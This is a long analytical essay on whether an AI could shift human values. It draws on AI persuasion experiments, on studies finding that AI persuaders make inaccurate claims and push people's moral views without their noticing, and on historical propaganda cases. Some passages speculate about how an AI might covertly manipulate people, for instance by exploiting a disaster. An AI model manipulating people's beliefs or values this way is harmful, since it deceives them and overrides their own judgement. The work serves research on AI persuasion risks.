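In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later the view had become so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question. A society's values can change this quickly even when individual adults' values are stable, through *cohort replacement*, in which older generations die and younger ones with different views take their place.

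Suppose a country's adults fall into six age groups of equal size, from people in their twenties to people in their seventies. Support for a new norm is 10% in the oldest group and rises by 10 points with each younger group, reaching 60% in the youngest. The average is 35%. Ten years later, the oldest group has died, everyone else has moved up one age group, and a new group of people in their twenties has arrived with 70% support. The average is now 45%, although no one has changed their mind.

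By the same arithmetic, this is a slow way to produce a particular result. If an AI could give every new generation a value that no living adult holds, a sixth of adults would hold it after ten years, half after thirty, and all of them after sixty.

### Are people hard to fool?

Mercier (2020), in *Not Born Yesterday*, argues that adults would resist change even if someone tried hard to persuade them. He reasons that if listening to others had usually harmed the listener, humans would have stopped listening, so they must have evolved ways of sorting good information from bad, which he calls open vigilance. People compare a message with what they already believe, judge the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means them well. When in doubt, they tend to keep their old opinion. Mercier concludes that most attempts at mass persuasion fail, including much advertising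 and state propaganda, and that those that seem to succeed mostly tell people what they were already inclined to accept.

People do believe many absurd things, but he argues that such beliefs have little effect on most of what they do. In 1969, for example, a rumour spread in the French city of Orléans that Jewish shopkeepers were abducting young women from their fitting rooms. Many people repeated it, but hardly anyone acted as if girls were really disappearing a few streets away.

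The best reply to Mercier accepts most of his argument. The vigilance he describes is open, meaning that good arguments and well-earned trust are supposed to persuade people, so a persuader who has both will succeed. People are also poor at spotting dishonest persuaders. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled many experiments and found that people told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. A persuader who reports only true facts, carefully chosen, gives listeners very little to detect. Mercier has a strong case that crowds are not gullible, but his evidence comes from human persuaders, who are seldom patient or well informed about each listener.

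Even a persuader who overcame all this would mostly have changed beliefs rather than values. To make the nurse care less about her children, it would have to work against whatever she inherited, a rule that nearly every society endorses, the example of the people around her, and a ranking of values that she has probably held for years. Arguing with adults therefore looks like a weak way to change broad values. Changing schools and living conditions seems more effective, but it takes decades and is environmental control rather than persuasion in the narrow sense. An AI that can only talk would first have to persuade the people who control them.

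## How far can today's AI move what people think and value?

In 2012 Alerus and his critics could only guess how persuasive a machine might be. Researchers can now test this with large language models, AIs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to produce fluent answers. In most experiments, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI that is trying to change their minds, and rate the statement again. A randomly chosen control group chats about something neutral or doesn't chat at all. If the first group ends at an average of 60 and the control group at 50, the AI has produced a ten *percentage-point shift*.

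Nearly all of this research measures attitudes to particular policies. A few recent experiments look at moral judgements or values, and they are much smaller.

### Opinions about policies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People ended up 9.4 points closer to the AI's position than the control group did, or 15.2 points closer if they had disagreed with it at the start. The researchers estimate that an AI combining everything that worked best would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among those who disagreed.

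They also compared different ways of making an AI more persuasive:

| Change to the AI | Extra shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be as persuasive as possible | 2.3 |
| Replacing one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a later one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Letting a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies | 2.3 for openly available models, 0.6 for the leading companies' models |
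| Using ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Giving it information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the adjustments a developer makes after a model's initial training on a large amount of text. The second model in the table had learned which replies tend to change minds by training on more than 56,000 earlier conversations. With its help, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the earlier version of GPT-4o.

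As the last row shows, giving some versions of the AI a participant's age, gender, party and her own explanation of her opinion never added as much as one point. This is surprising, since people often fear that an AI will persuade them by finding out exactly who they are. Perhaps a questionnaire reveals too little. These experiments did not test anything like an AI that had talked to the nurse every evening for a year and learned which colleagues she admires and what she feels guilty about.

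Providing a lot of information worked best. Strategies that put more checkable claims into a conversation persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Two methods with stronger grounding in psychology did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. One was moral reframing, which presents a policy as serving values the listener already holds. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks open questions, listens without judging and exchanges personal stories.

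This bears on how much of the shift could be a change in values. If an AI moves opinions mainly by supplying claims, then it is probably changing the beliefs that connect people's values to a policy, and leaving the values where they were. (The experiments didn't measure values, so this is an inference from the method that worked.)

Many of the claims were false. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of them accurate overall, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion improved. The later version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to use facts, and 78% of the time with other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the false claims do not seem to be the reason people were persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model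 to make information up, it produced more false claims and persuaded no better. Accuracy may fall because an AI that has to produce a great many claims at once runs out of good ones.

### Against debaters and canvassers

A ten-point shift is hard to judge without knowing how far a person could move someone in the same conversation. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in typed conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and covered ten policies.

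The researchers gave the humans generous conditions. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI won anyway:

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
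| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the last row, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used about 50% more facts, but their improvement in persuasiveness was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

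The AI also did better than humans at persuading opponents. Of the people who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human. Some of them may have opposed it only slightly, but this is still a large effect for a 15-minute conversation. It counts against Alerus's suggestion that his critics were exaggerating what cleverer persuasion could do.

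The AI's lead seems to have come from writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per message and sent them almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. One of Alerus's commenters had worried about an AI that matched the most manipulative person alive. On single policies, in writing and between strangers, AI has passed the best human persuaders that researchers could recruit, but there is no sign that it did so by understanding its listeners more deeply.

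People were bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. This is a problem for Mercier's view that humans sort good information from bad. His best defence is that listeners couldn't look anything up mid-conversation and had no reason to distrust a stranger who sounded well informed. They also risked little, because a mistaken opinion about national policy rarely harms the person who holds it.

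Hackenburg and colleagues recruited canvassers partly because earlier field experiments had found them highly effective at durably changing political attitudes through long conversations. In this experiment they did no better than the tournament's amateurs. But they were typing, and much of a canvasser's skill may depend on talking face to face. They were also arguing for policies that the debaters had chosen. So the result shows that AI is better at text-based persuasion, but not whether it could match a good canvasser in person. Deep canvassing may also suit people better than machines, because canvassers can tell true stories from their own lives, which a machine cannot do.

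On the other hand, a canvassing campaign has to pay someone for every conversation, while an AI can hold a million at once. The harder problem for both is getting people to listen. The participants in these experiments had signed up and were paid to take part, but most people would never start such a conversation or would leave long before the fourteenth minute.

### What remains after ten months

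Short experiments can't tell a change of mind from a passing impression. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after one month and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o was still there. For the later experiments they waited much longer. In September 2026, 2,782 of the people who had discussed policies rated them again, a median of ten months after their conversations:

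| Persuader | Shift straight afterwards | Shift months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The 0.4 points that remained from the human persuaders could easily be due to chance. The AI's remaining 1.9 points probably aren't, although the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.3. The researchers registered plans in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up, so its results deserve a little less confidence.

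These numbers fit what Kiley and Vaisey found about American adults, whose answers mostly varied around a personal baseline. About six-sevenths of the AI's effect behaved like a temporary influence of that kind. The rest behaved like a lasting change, but an average can't show whether most people moved a little or a few moved a lot. The difference matters for Alerus, because a persuader that permanently converts one person in twenty could try again with the others.

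It is unknown whether further conversations would persuade people more. Each one might add to what remained of the last one's effect, or people might tire of the subject and stop responding. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. It matters more for value change than the size of any single effect, because nobody expects a person's values to change in 14 minutes.

### Getting people to act

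An AI that wanted the nurse to take the better-paid job would need her to sign a contract, and agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire is a poor substitute for that. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 adults in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and an email address. After a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. (These points are shares of people who acted, so they can't be compared directly with shifts on the agreement scale.)

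How much an approach changed people's opinions was nearly unrelated to how well it got them to act, as measured by signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. A correlation of 0 would mean no connection, and 1 would mean that signatures rose in exact proportion to opinion change.

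This doesn't prove that there is no connection, because with only eight strategies, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any connection harder to see. But the pattern among them also suggests a lack of connection. Supplying facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing opinions and the least effective for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act produced 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies produced 23.7.

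Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not support the petition at first, but increased signatures mostly among people who already did. A nurse who has always wanted predictable shifts, for example, only needs someone to show her the petition and suggest that she sign it, so her signature results from a value she already had.

The same applies to money. In the last of the experiments with canvassers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser from a firm that had collected for the charity for years. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same people another £1, and neither conversation had any detectable effect on how much they donated. If the AI had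 made people more generous, or made them care more about children abroad, some of that should have shown up in the second gift, so it probably changed only the first decision.

A single decision can still lead to larger changes, as it did for the nurse who took the better-paid job and got used to missing bedtime. The decisions in the experiments were much smaller, since signing took a minute and the bonus was £1. But the results suggest that an AI could most easily change people's lives by finding those who are already partly willing.

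### Moral judgements

Policy opinions are attitudes, but Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) claim in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* to have changed people's values, which run deeper. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and showed them short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. Participants rated how immoral each act was on a nine-point scale and how severely the person deserved punishment. They then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and had neutral conversations about four others with another chatbot.

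The direction of the push depended on the first rating. If someone rated an act above 5, the chatbot argued for a more lenient view, and if she rated it below 5, it argued for a stricter one. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the scenarios again:

| Conversation | Rating before | Straight afterwards | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
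| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The changes lasted for the full two weeks, whereas the shifts in policy opinions faded quickly. The differences between the second and third ratings were small enough to be due to chance, although Teng and colleagues describe the changes as growing stronger.

The design could produce much the same table without any persuasion. Suppose a participant's settled view of the manager is a 6, but her answers vary between 4 and 8 with her mood. If she happens to answer 8, the chatbot argues for leniency, and her next answer will probably be lower whatever it says. After a 4, it argues for strictness, and her next answer will probably be higher. This is called regression to the mean. The neutral scenarios don't reveal it in the main comparison, which averages high and low first ratings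 together, so the two movements cancel out. The effect could even look stronger after two weeks than after a few minutes, because by then people have forgotten their first rating.

Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, and regression to the mean alone might not explain a jump of more than a point in the stricter direction. A better design would have chosen the direction of the push at random. The study had about 50 students from one university, and only 26 in the group that moved most, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on its size.

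The chatbot may have changed people's beliefs about particular imagined cases rather than their values. Someone who comes to think the promotion less immoral, for example, may have decided that the manager was helping a relative through a bad year. If her values had changed, she would also be more tolerant of favouritism in cases that the chatbot never mentioned. The participants' ratings of the neutral scenarios hardly changed, so there is no sign of a general shift in strictness, although pushing people in both directions would partly hide one. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how much punishment people wanted, either. The researchers say that its instructions did not mention punishment and that punishing is a separate judgement. That may be right, but someone whose standards had changed would probably apply them to punishment as well.

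Teng and colleagues are most worried that people seemed not to notice the influence. Participants rated the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one as about equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is rather indirect, since a person can notice that someone is arguing with her and still like him. Rahman and colleagues summarise experiments with writing assistants that give the finding some support. People who wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of a debate later leaned towards that side. Most of them were unaware of the influence, and warnings did not reduce it. If influence of this kind usually goes unnoticed, the outrage Alerus relied on may never start.

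### Value priorities

Rahman and colleagues measured values directly, using a questionnaire based on Schwartz's circle. Their 200 American participants wrote advice on three real dilemmas, one after another. One, similar to the nurse's, involved a person choosing between a better-paid job in another city and staying in a city their partner liked. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the second dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed summary written by AI. The chatbots had instructions to help people think and not to recommend anything.

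After each dilemma, participants rated how closely they resembled people in a series of short portraits, each of which expressed a value. The scale ran from 1 to 6. The researchers were interested in the balance between two halves of the circle:

personal focus = average rating of personal values − average rating of social values

The personal values include ambition and independence, and the social ones include security, tradition and concern for others. If the nurse gave the personal values 4.0 on average and the social values 4.4, her score would be −0.4, about where the participants started. The conversations raised scores by 0.31 to 0.43 compared with reading the summary, so she would end up giving both sets of values roughly equal weight. A change of that size would move an average participant above about two-thirds of the group.

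One dilemma later, in the same half-hour session, the difference from the comparison group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08. Most of the effect had clearly gone, although with only 50 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a remaining effect of 0.1 or 0.2 points.

The score makes even the temporary change look more dramatic than it was. Participants' priorities changed because they rated success and ambition higher after the conversation, while their ratings of concern for others didn't fall much. To make the nurse indifferent to bedtime, an AI would need to lower the nurse's concern for others.

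The experiment shows that a conversation can shift people's priorities even when nobody intends it, and that all three companies' models shifted them in the same direction. It doesn't rule out longer-lasting changes, because it didn't test deliberate attempts to change people's values. Rahman and colleagues point out that even a brief shift can matter if it happens when someone is making a decision. Someone who accepts a job in another city while ambition is unusually important to them will still be living there after their priorities return to normal.

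### Deliberate attempts to change values

Psychologists were trying to change people's values long before chatbots existed. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022), a review of such experiments, describes values as relatively stable but not immutable. According to Rahman and colleagues, a review of 25 of these experiments found small to medium effects on the priorities people report. Some experimenters asked participants to analyse their reasons for holding a value. Others brought a value to mind, reminded people of death, or used self-confrontation to make them dissatisfied.

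Most of these studies measured the effect immediately, so they may have captured the same kind of temporary shift. The most impressive exception is a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others, whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. It is perhaps the best evidence that words alone can change a broad value for more than a few hours. But nearly everyone approves of caring more about others, so a person who becomes kinder will have her friends' support. If an AI tried to weaken her attachment to her children, everyone around her would oppose the change.

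Four weeks is also too short to tell whether the kinder participants' change in values lasted. In one experiment, around 40% of an AI's effect on policy opinions remained after one month. In another, only about a seventh remained after ten months. The two experiments used different models, so the figures can't be combined to show how quickly the effect fades.

### Weeks of conversation

A brief chat is in any case a poor model of how an AI would go about changing someone's values. Several longer trials exist, but they measured other things:

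- Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, collected conversations from 770 Italian adults, who each talked to the same AI about the same topic once a week for four weeks. After each session they reported how much their opinion had changed and how firmly they still held their original view. The topics were climate change, anxiety about mathematics and health misinformation. Everyone talked to an AI, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it.
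- *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers asked whether participants would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal matters.
- *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial of Replika, a chatbot that people use as a friend or partner. It concerned the users' social health and their relationships with other people.

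The second of these comes closest to the question. Someone who comes to prefer confiding in an AI has a new preference, which could eventually affect what she values in her friends. But she may still want the same things from a conversation and have found that the AI is available at three in the morning.

None of these experiments shows that an AI has lastingly changed how people rank their values. The ones that found lasting effects measured opinions about a policy or ratings of a single scene. The one that measured people's rankings after they talked to an AI found that the rankings had mostly returned to normal within the session. To show a lasting change, researchers would have to measure people's values, have an AI try to change them for months, and measure them again perhaps a year after it stopped. They would also need to check whether the new priorities guided choices the AI had never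 discussed. An ethics committee is unlikely to approve such a study if the new values were bad ones, so we may never have this kind of evidence.

These results are even further from showing that an AI could change a whole population. Suppose every adult in a country had one 14-minute conversation with an AI about the same policy and responded as the paid volunteers did. Ten months later, the country's average opinion of that policy would have moved by 1.9 points out of 100. That might decide a close referendum, but people would still disagree about the policy for much the same reasons as before. The estimate also assumes that nobody else used an AI to argue the other side.

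## Have whole populations been led to new values before, and who resisted?

Governments, churches and companies have spent years trying to change what a whole country cares about, which no experimenter has done. Both sides in Alerus's thread used such episodes as evidence. But most of the persuaders also had police, schools or several generations to work with, so it takes some work to find out how much of each change came from words.

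### Nazi Germany

The Nazi party won less than 3% of the vote in Germany's national election of 1928 and more than 37% in July 1932. Many people at the time thought Adolf Hitler's speeches explained his rise. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, counted 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million.

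Comparing the places he visited with all the others would be misleading, because his party chose the venues. It preferred populous counties and, once he began to travel by plane, counties near an airfield. Selb and Munzert therefore matched each county he visited with a similar one that he had not, leaving out the immediate neighbours, whose residents might have gone to hear him. They then calculated:

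effect of his visits = change in the Nazi vote where he spoke − change in the Nazi vote in similar places where he did not

Most of the estimates were within one percentage point of zero. Repeated visits and larger crowds made no clear difference. The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932, when the government allowed only six days of campaigning. Hitler hired a plane and made 21 appearances, while his opponent, President Hindenburg, stayed out of the campaign. The visits won Hitler some votes, but he still lost.

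This method compares places, so it would miss any effect that spread evenly across the country. Selb and Munzert doubt there was much of an even effect, because most of the press and radio opposed Hitler before 1933. They think mass unemployment, weak support for democracy and weak institutions helped the Nazis more than his charisma did. Votes are also poor evidence of values, since a man who had lost his job could vote for the party without sharing its view of Jews.

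Radio helped the Nazis only after they controlled it. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with good and bad reception. While earlier governments used radio for their own political news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the broadcasts became pro-Nazi, and by the March election radio was increasing the Nazi vote. Under the dictatorship, radio propaganda led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities, especially in places with a history of antisemitism. But where antisemitism had historically been weak, the broadcasts repelled some listeners and reduced support for Nazi policies, even though the regime jailed its critics.

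The regime had more success with children. It rewrote the school curriculum around race, made membership of the Hitler Youth compulsory, and filled 45 of the 105 pages in that organisation's training handbook with racial ideology. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for traces of this in surveys from 1996 and 2006, which covered about 5,300 people in 264 towns. They counted people as committed antisemites if they gave strongly hostile answers to three questions, one of which was whether Jews were partly to blame for their own persecution. About 4% of all respondents met this standard, compared with about 10% of those born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended. (Men born in the 1920s did not stand out. Voigtländer and Voth suspect that many of the most fanatical had volunteered for Waffen-SS units and died in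 them.)

The effect was strongest where the schools could build on existing prejudice. Several German parties campaigned mainly against Jews between 1890 and 1912, and their vote shares show where hostility was common before the Nazis existed. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that being born in the 1930s raised a person's chance of being a committed antisemite by about 4 percentage points in districts where those parties had won no votes, and by about 12 points where they had won 20%.

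Towns with more radios, cinema seats or party members showed no extra effect on these children, so Voigtländer and Voth attribute most of the effect to schools and youth organisations. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because every town had Nazi schools and so none could serve as a comparison. Their finding about what people thought half a century later need not contradict Adena and colleagues, who measured what people did at the time.

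The effects of twelve years of Nazi schooling were still visible sixty years later, and in towns where it had worked best, people born after 1945 were also more antisemitic. Yet about nine in ten of those who had been through it were not committed antisemites when surveyed. Nobody knows what the share was in 1945, since they had spent decades in countries that condemned Nazism, and some had surely learned to keep their views to themselves. A government that teaches every six-year-old and imprisons anyone who objects has full control of the environment. The Nazis' persuasion of adults achieved much less in the years when they had to compete for them.

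### Does the war show humanity resisting?

Alerus thought so. He said other countries "refused to be assimilated" and went to war. One commenter replied that the Nazis lost because the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States were stronger. Another thought that most of the world would have left Germany alone if it had done the same things to its own minorities without attacking anyone.

The order of events supports the critics. The Nazis stripped German Jews of their citizenship in 1935, and the following summer 49 countries sent teams to the Berlin Olympics. In July 1938 delegates from 32 countries met at Évian, in France, to discuss Jewish refugees, and nearly all the countries declined to take many more. After the pogrom that November, a Gallup poll found that 94% of Americans disapproved of how the Nazis treated Jews, but more than 70% opposed letting in more Jewish exiles. Britain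 and France declared war when Germany invaded Poland. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany and fought it only after Germany attacked, and the United States entered the war after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor. These countries were defending their own territory and security. What German schools taught had outraged many foreigners for years, but no government had intervened by force because of it.

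In the summer of 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, preached against the Nazi regime's secret killing of disabled patients. The regime had gassed more than 70,000 of them by then, and many families had guessed what was happening. Hitler halted the gassing within weeks. Historians disagree about how much the sermons mattered, because the programme had roughly reached its original target and doctors went on killing patients more discreetly with drugs and starvation. No protest on that scale followed when the regime began deporting German Jews that autumn. Outrage may have constrained even this government in a case where Germans feared for their own relatives, but it did more to change the method than to end the killing.

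The resistance that defeated the Nazis was a response to invasion. An AI that only talks to people doesn't invade anyone, so the war is weak evidence about whether anyone would stop such an AI.

### Seventy years of Soviet atheism

Few governments have tried as hard to remove a value as the Soviet Union, whose Communist Party wanted to end religion. *Forced Secularization in Soviet Russia* (Froese, 2004) describes the force and persuasion it used. The state killed or imprisoned clergy, closed churches, and melted down church bells for their metal. It introduced a six-day week so that Sundays would usually fall on working days. Schools told children to convert a family member to atheism as homework, and a museum displayed a calculation that Noah's ark was too small for all the animals. The League of Militant Atheists, which campaigned against religion, claimed over 5.6 million members in 1932,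 three times as many as the party. The League planned a million local cells and expected a fully secular society by 1937.

That year the League's president, Emelian Yaroslavsky, had a question about religion added to the national census to show what the League had achieved. About 56% of the population said they were believers, at a time when saying so could be dangerous. Officials soon stopped the analysis, and no later Soviet census included the question.

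Practice fell much further than belief did:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Russian Orthodox churches open | 54,000 (1914) | 4,200 (1941) |
| Church confirmations in Estonia | 10,000 (1957) | 488 (1970) |
| People who called themselves believers | nearly all (1900) | about 56% (1937) |

By 1970 only 4% of Russian parents attended church, and half of those left their children at home, presumably to protect them. These figures come from childhood memories collected around 1990, because the Soviet state kept no attendance records. In Estonia, officials had offered teenagers an attractive substitute, a coming-of-age festival called the Summer Days of Youth, which let families celebrate without risking anyone's career. It grew from 36 participants in 1957 to about 7,000 in 1961.

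Yet the share of convinced atheists stayed small. Froese puts it at less than a quarter of Russians, even on generous estimates, and at about 5% after the Soviet Union fell. Another of his articles, *After Atheism* (2004), reports that about 100 million people across the former Soviet Union joined religious groups for the first time. He blames the campaign's failure on its message and the people who delivered it. The campaigners knew little about religion and attacked it as a mistaken theory about the sky. In one pamphlet, they asked peasants to choose between prayers and a tractor. Some peasants responded by fixing crosses to their tractors and having priests bless the machines.

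Persecution also created sympathy for its victims. In the chapter *Dreams of Secularization* (2008), Froese writes that banning religious activity could inspire belief as a way to oppose injustice. He adds that Yaroslavsky himself compared religion to a nail: the harder you hit it, the deeper it goes. In *Subversive Atheism*, Freeze (2012) argues that the regime's early policy even enabled a religious upsurge in the 1920s.

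The party failed to reach its own goal, but Froese's figures still show an enormous change. Nearly everyone believed in 1900, and by around 1970 about half the population did, according to an estimate that did not rely on Soviet officials. A Soviet survey of 60,000 people in the Voronezh region in the late 1960s found that only 22% were believers. Some people no doubt hid their faith from government interviewers. Some who professed faith in the 1990s may likewise have been following a new fashion as they had followed the old one, so the religious revival can't show exactly how many had believed in secret.

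Communist pressure against religion had more lasting effects in East Germany. According to Tom Smith's *Beliefs about God across Time and Countries* (2012), about half of people in the former East Germany said in 2008 that they did not believe in God, compared with about a tenth in the former West. East Germany executed far fewer believers than the Soviet Union and relied more on pressure through schools and careers and on its own coming-of-age ceremony. The region was already less devout, but the state's quieter methods may also have given people less to rebel against.

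### Growing up under a different system

East Germany also offers evidence about values other than religion, because the two halves of Germany lived under opposed systems from 1945 until they reunified in 1990. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after allowing for poorer people gaining more from both. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived longest under communism. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2005), the two economists recognise that 45 years of dictatorship might instead have turned people against the state.

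Propaganda is only one possible cause. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, an NBER research summary, mentions teaching the virtues of communism in schools. But people may also have come to expect a job and a nursery place from the state because it had provided them for decades. If so, living under the system changed them more than propaganda did.

The comparison is also flawed because the two regions already differed before 1945, as Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) show in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*. The east had a larger working class and lower church attendance, for example. About a fifth of East Germans then left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up, and they were probably less keen on socialism than those who stayed. Part of the gap may therefore predate communism or reflect who stayed. These objections apply less to the finding about age,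 although older people could differ for other reasons.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln expected the gap to close within one or two generations. They attributed about a third of the narrowing to cohort replacement and the rest to individuals changing their preferences as they lived under the new system. That is more adult change than Kiley and Vaisey's American figures would suggest. Their forecast may have been optimistic, since *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) reports that a gap remained 27 years after reunification and was closing more slowly than before. It also finds signs that parents were passing these preferences on to children born after communism ended.

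A more recent experiment in schooling isolates the effect of the lessons better. Between 2004 and 2010 China introduced new textbooks, province by province, that were explicitly intended to shape young people's ideology. Students who started secondary school in the same year could therefore have different textbooks if they lived in different provinces. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and used these differences to separate the effect of the books from the effect of age or home region. Students who had used the new books thought better of China's system of government, had different views of democracy and were more sceptical of free markets.

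The students were among the most academically successful in the country, so the textbooks probably didn't influence only weak or uninformed students. But these are stated opinions, and the students may have repeated the approved answers they had just spent three years learning. The evidence that their behaviour changed was mixed. The textbooks may have changed attitudes to the state without changing any deeper standard. Nobody seems to have organised against the new chapter on politics, and parents who had grown up with older propaganda may not have noticed the difference.

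### A ban that strengthened what it was meant to weaken

American parents did notice when states removed German from their children's schools. After the First World War, many Americans saw the large German-speaking minority as disloyal, and in 1919 Ohio and Indiana banned the teaching of German in elementary schools. Lawmakers hoped the children would grow up simply American. *Backlash* (Fouka, 2020) compares children of German parents who were young enough for the ban to affect them with slightly older ones, and with children of the same ages in neighboring states without such a law.

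The ban had the opposite effect. As adults, the affected children were more likely to marry someone of German descent and to give their own children distinctively German names, and less likely to volunteer for the army in the Second World War. The effects were stronger where the Lutheran church, a centre of German community life, had more influence. A plausible explanation is that parents and congregations compensated, perhaps more than fully, for what the schools had stopped providing.

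This is one of the clearest demonstrations that an attempt to change people can backfire, because it traces their reaction in choices they made decades later. But it may not generalise. *How Do Immigrants Respond to Discrimination?* (Fouka, 2019) found that German immigrants responded to hostility during the First World War by trying harder to assimilate. They Americanised their names and applied for citizenship, especially in the states where the hostility was worst. Hostility from neighbours can make it safer to blend in, whereas the school bans threatened something parents wanted to pass on, and parents had churches in which to organise against them. The Supreme Court struck down a similar law in Nebraska in 1923, but by then some children had already spent several years under the bans.

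### Japan after 1945

A commenter in the thread pointed out that the Japanese had become rather fond of the Americans who defeated them, and guessed that conquered people often end up satisfied. Alerus thought Japan was an odd example of a conquest, but it is still the best-known case of a country accepting values that a foreign army brought.

Until 1945 Japanese schools taught children to revere the emperor and be ready to die for him. The American-led occupation, which lasted until 1952, gave women the vote, redistributed farmland, removed militarist teaching from the schools and drafted a constitution that renounced war. In May 1946 a newspaper poll of educated Japanese found that about 70% approved of renouncing war. Almost no one resisted violently, and the constitution remained in force for decades after the occupation ended.

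Force made all this possible, and the occupiers' censors banned criticism of the occupation and even any mention of the censorship. But *Embracing Defeat* (Dower, 1999) describes a population that did much of the changing itself. Some three million Japanese had died, the cities were in ruins, and the leaders who had demanded these sacrifices were discredited. Japan had also elected governments and campaigned for women's votes before the militarists took over, so the reforms revived ideas that already had Japanese supporters. The Americans kept the emperor on his throne, so the Japanese did not have to choose between the new order and the person they most revered.

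People therefore don't always become outraged when an outsider changes their values. Outrage was weak in this case because events had discredited the old values, while the new ones gave tenants land and brought sons home alive. An AI couldn't easily bring about a lost war just by talking, but it could wait for a disaster and then offer an explanation of what caused it.

### Religion through friends

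The early Christians had neither schools nor an army. Stark (1996), in *The Rise of Christianity*, asks how a tiny sect could nevertheless come to include about half of the Roman Empire's 60 million people within three centuries. He assumes that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% every ten years:

Christians in year t = 1,000 × 1.4^((t − 40) ÷ 10)

| Year | Christians | Share of the empire |
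|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.002% |
| 100 | 7,500 | 0.01% |
| 200 | 218,000 | 0.4% |
| 300 | 6.3 million | 10.5% |
| 350 | 33.9 million | 56.5% |

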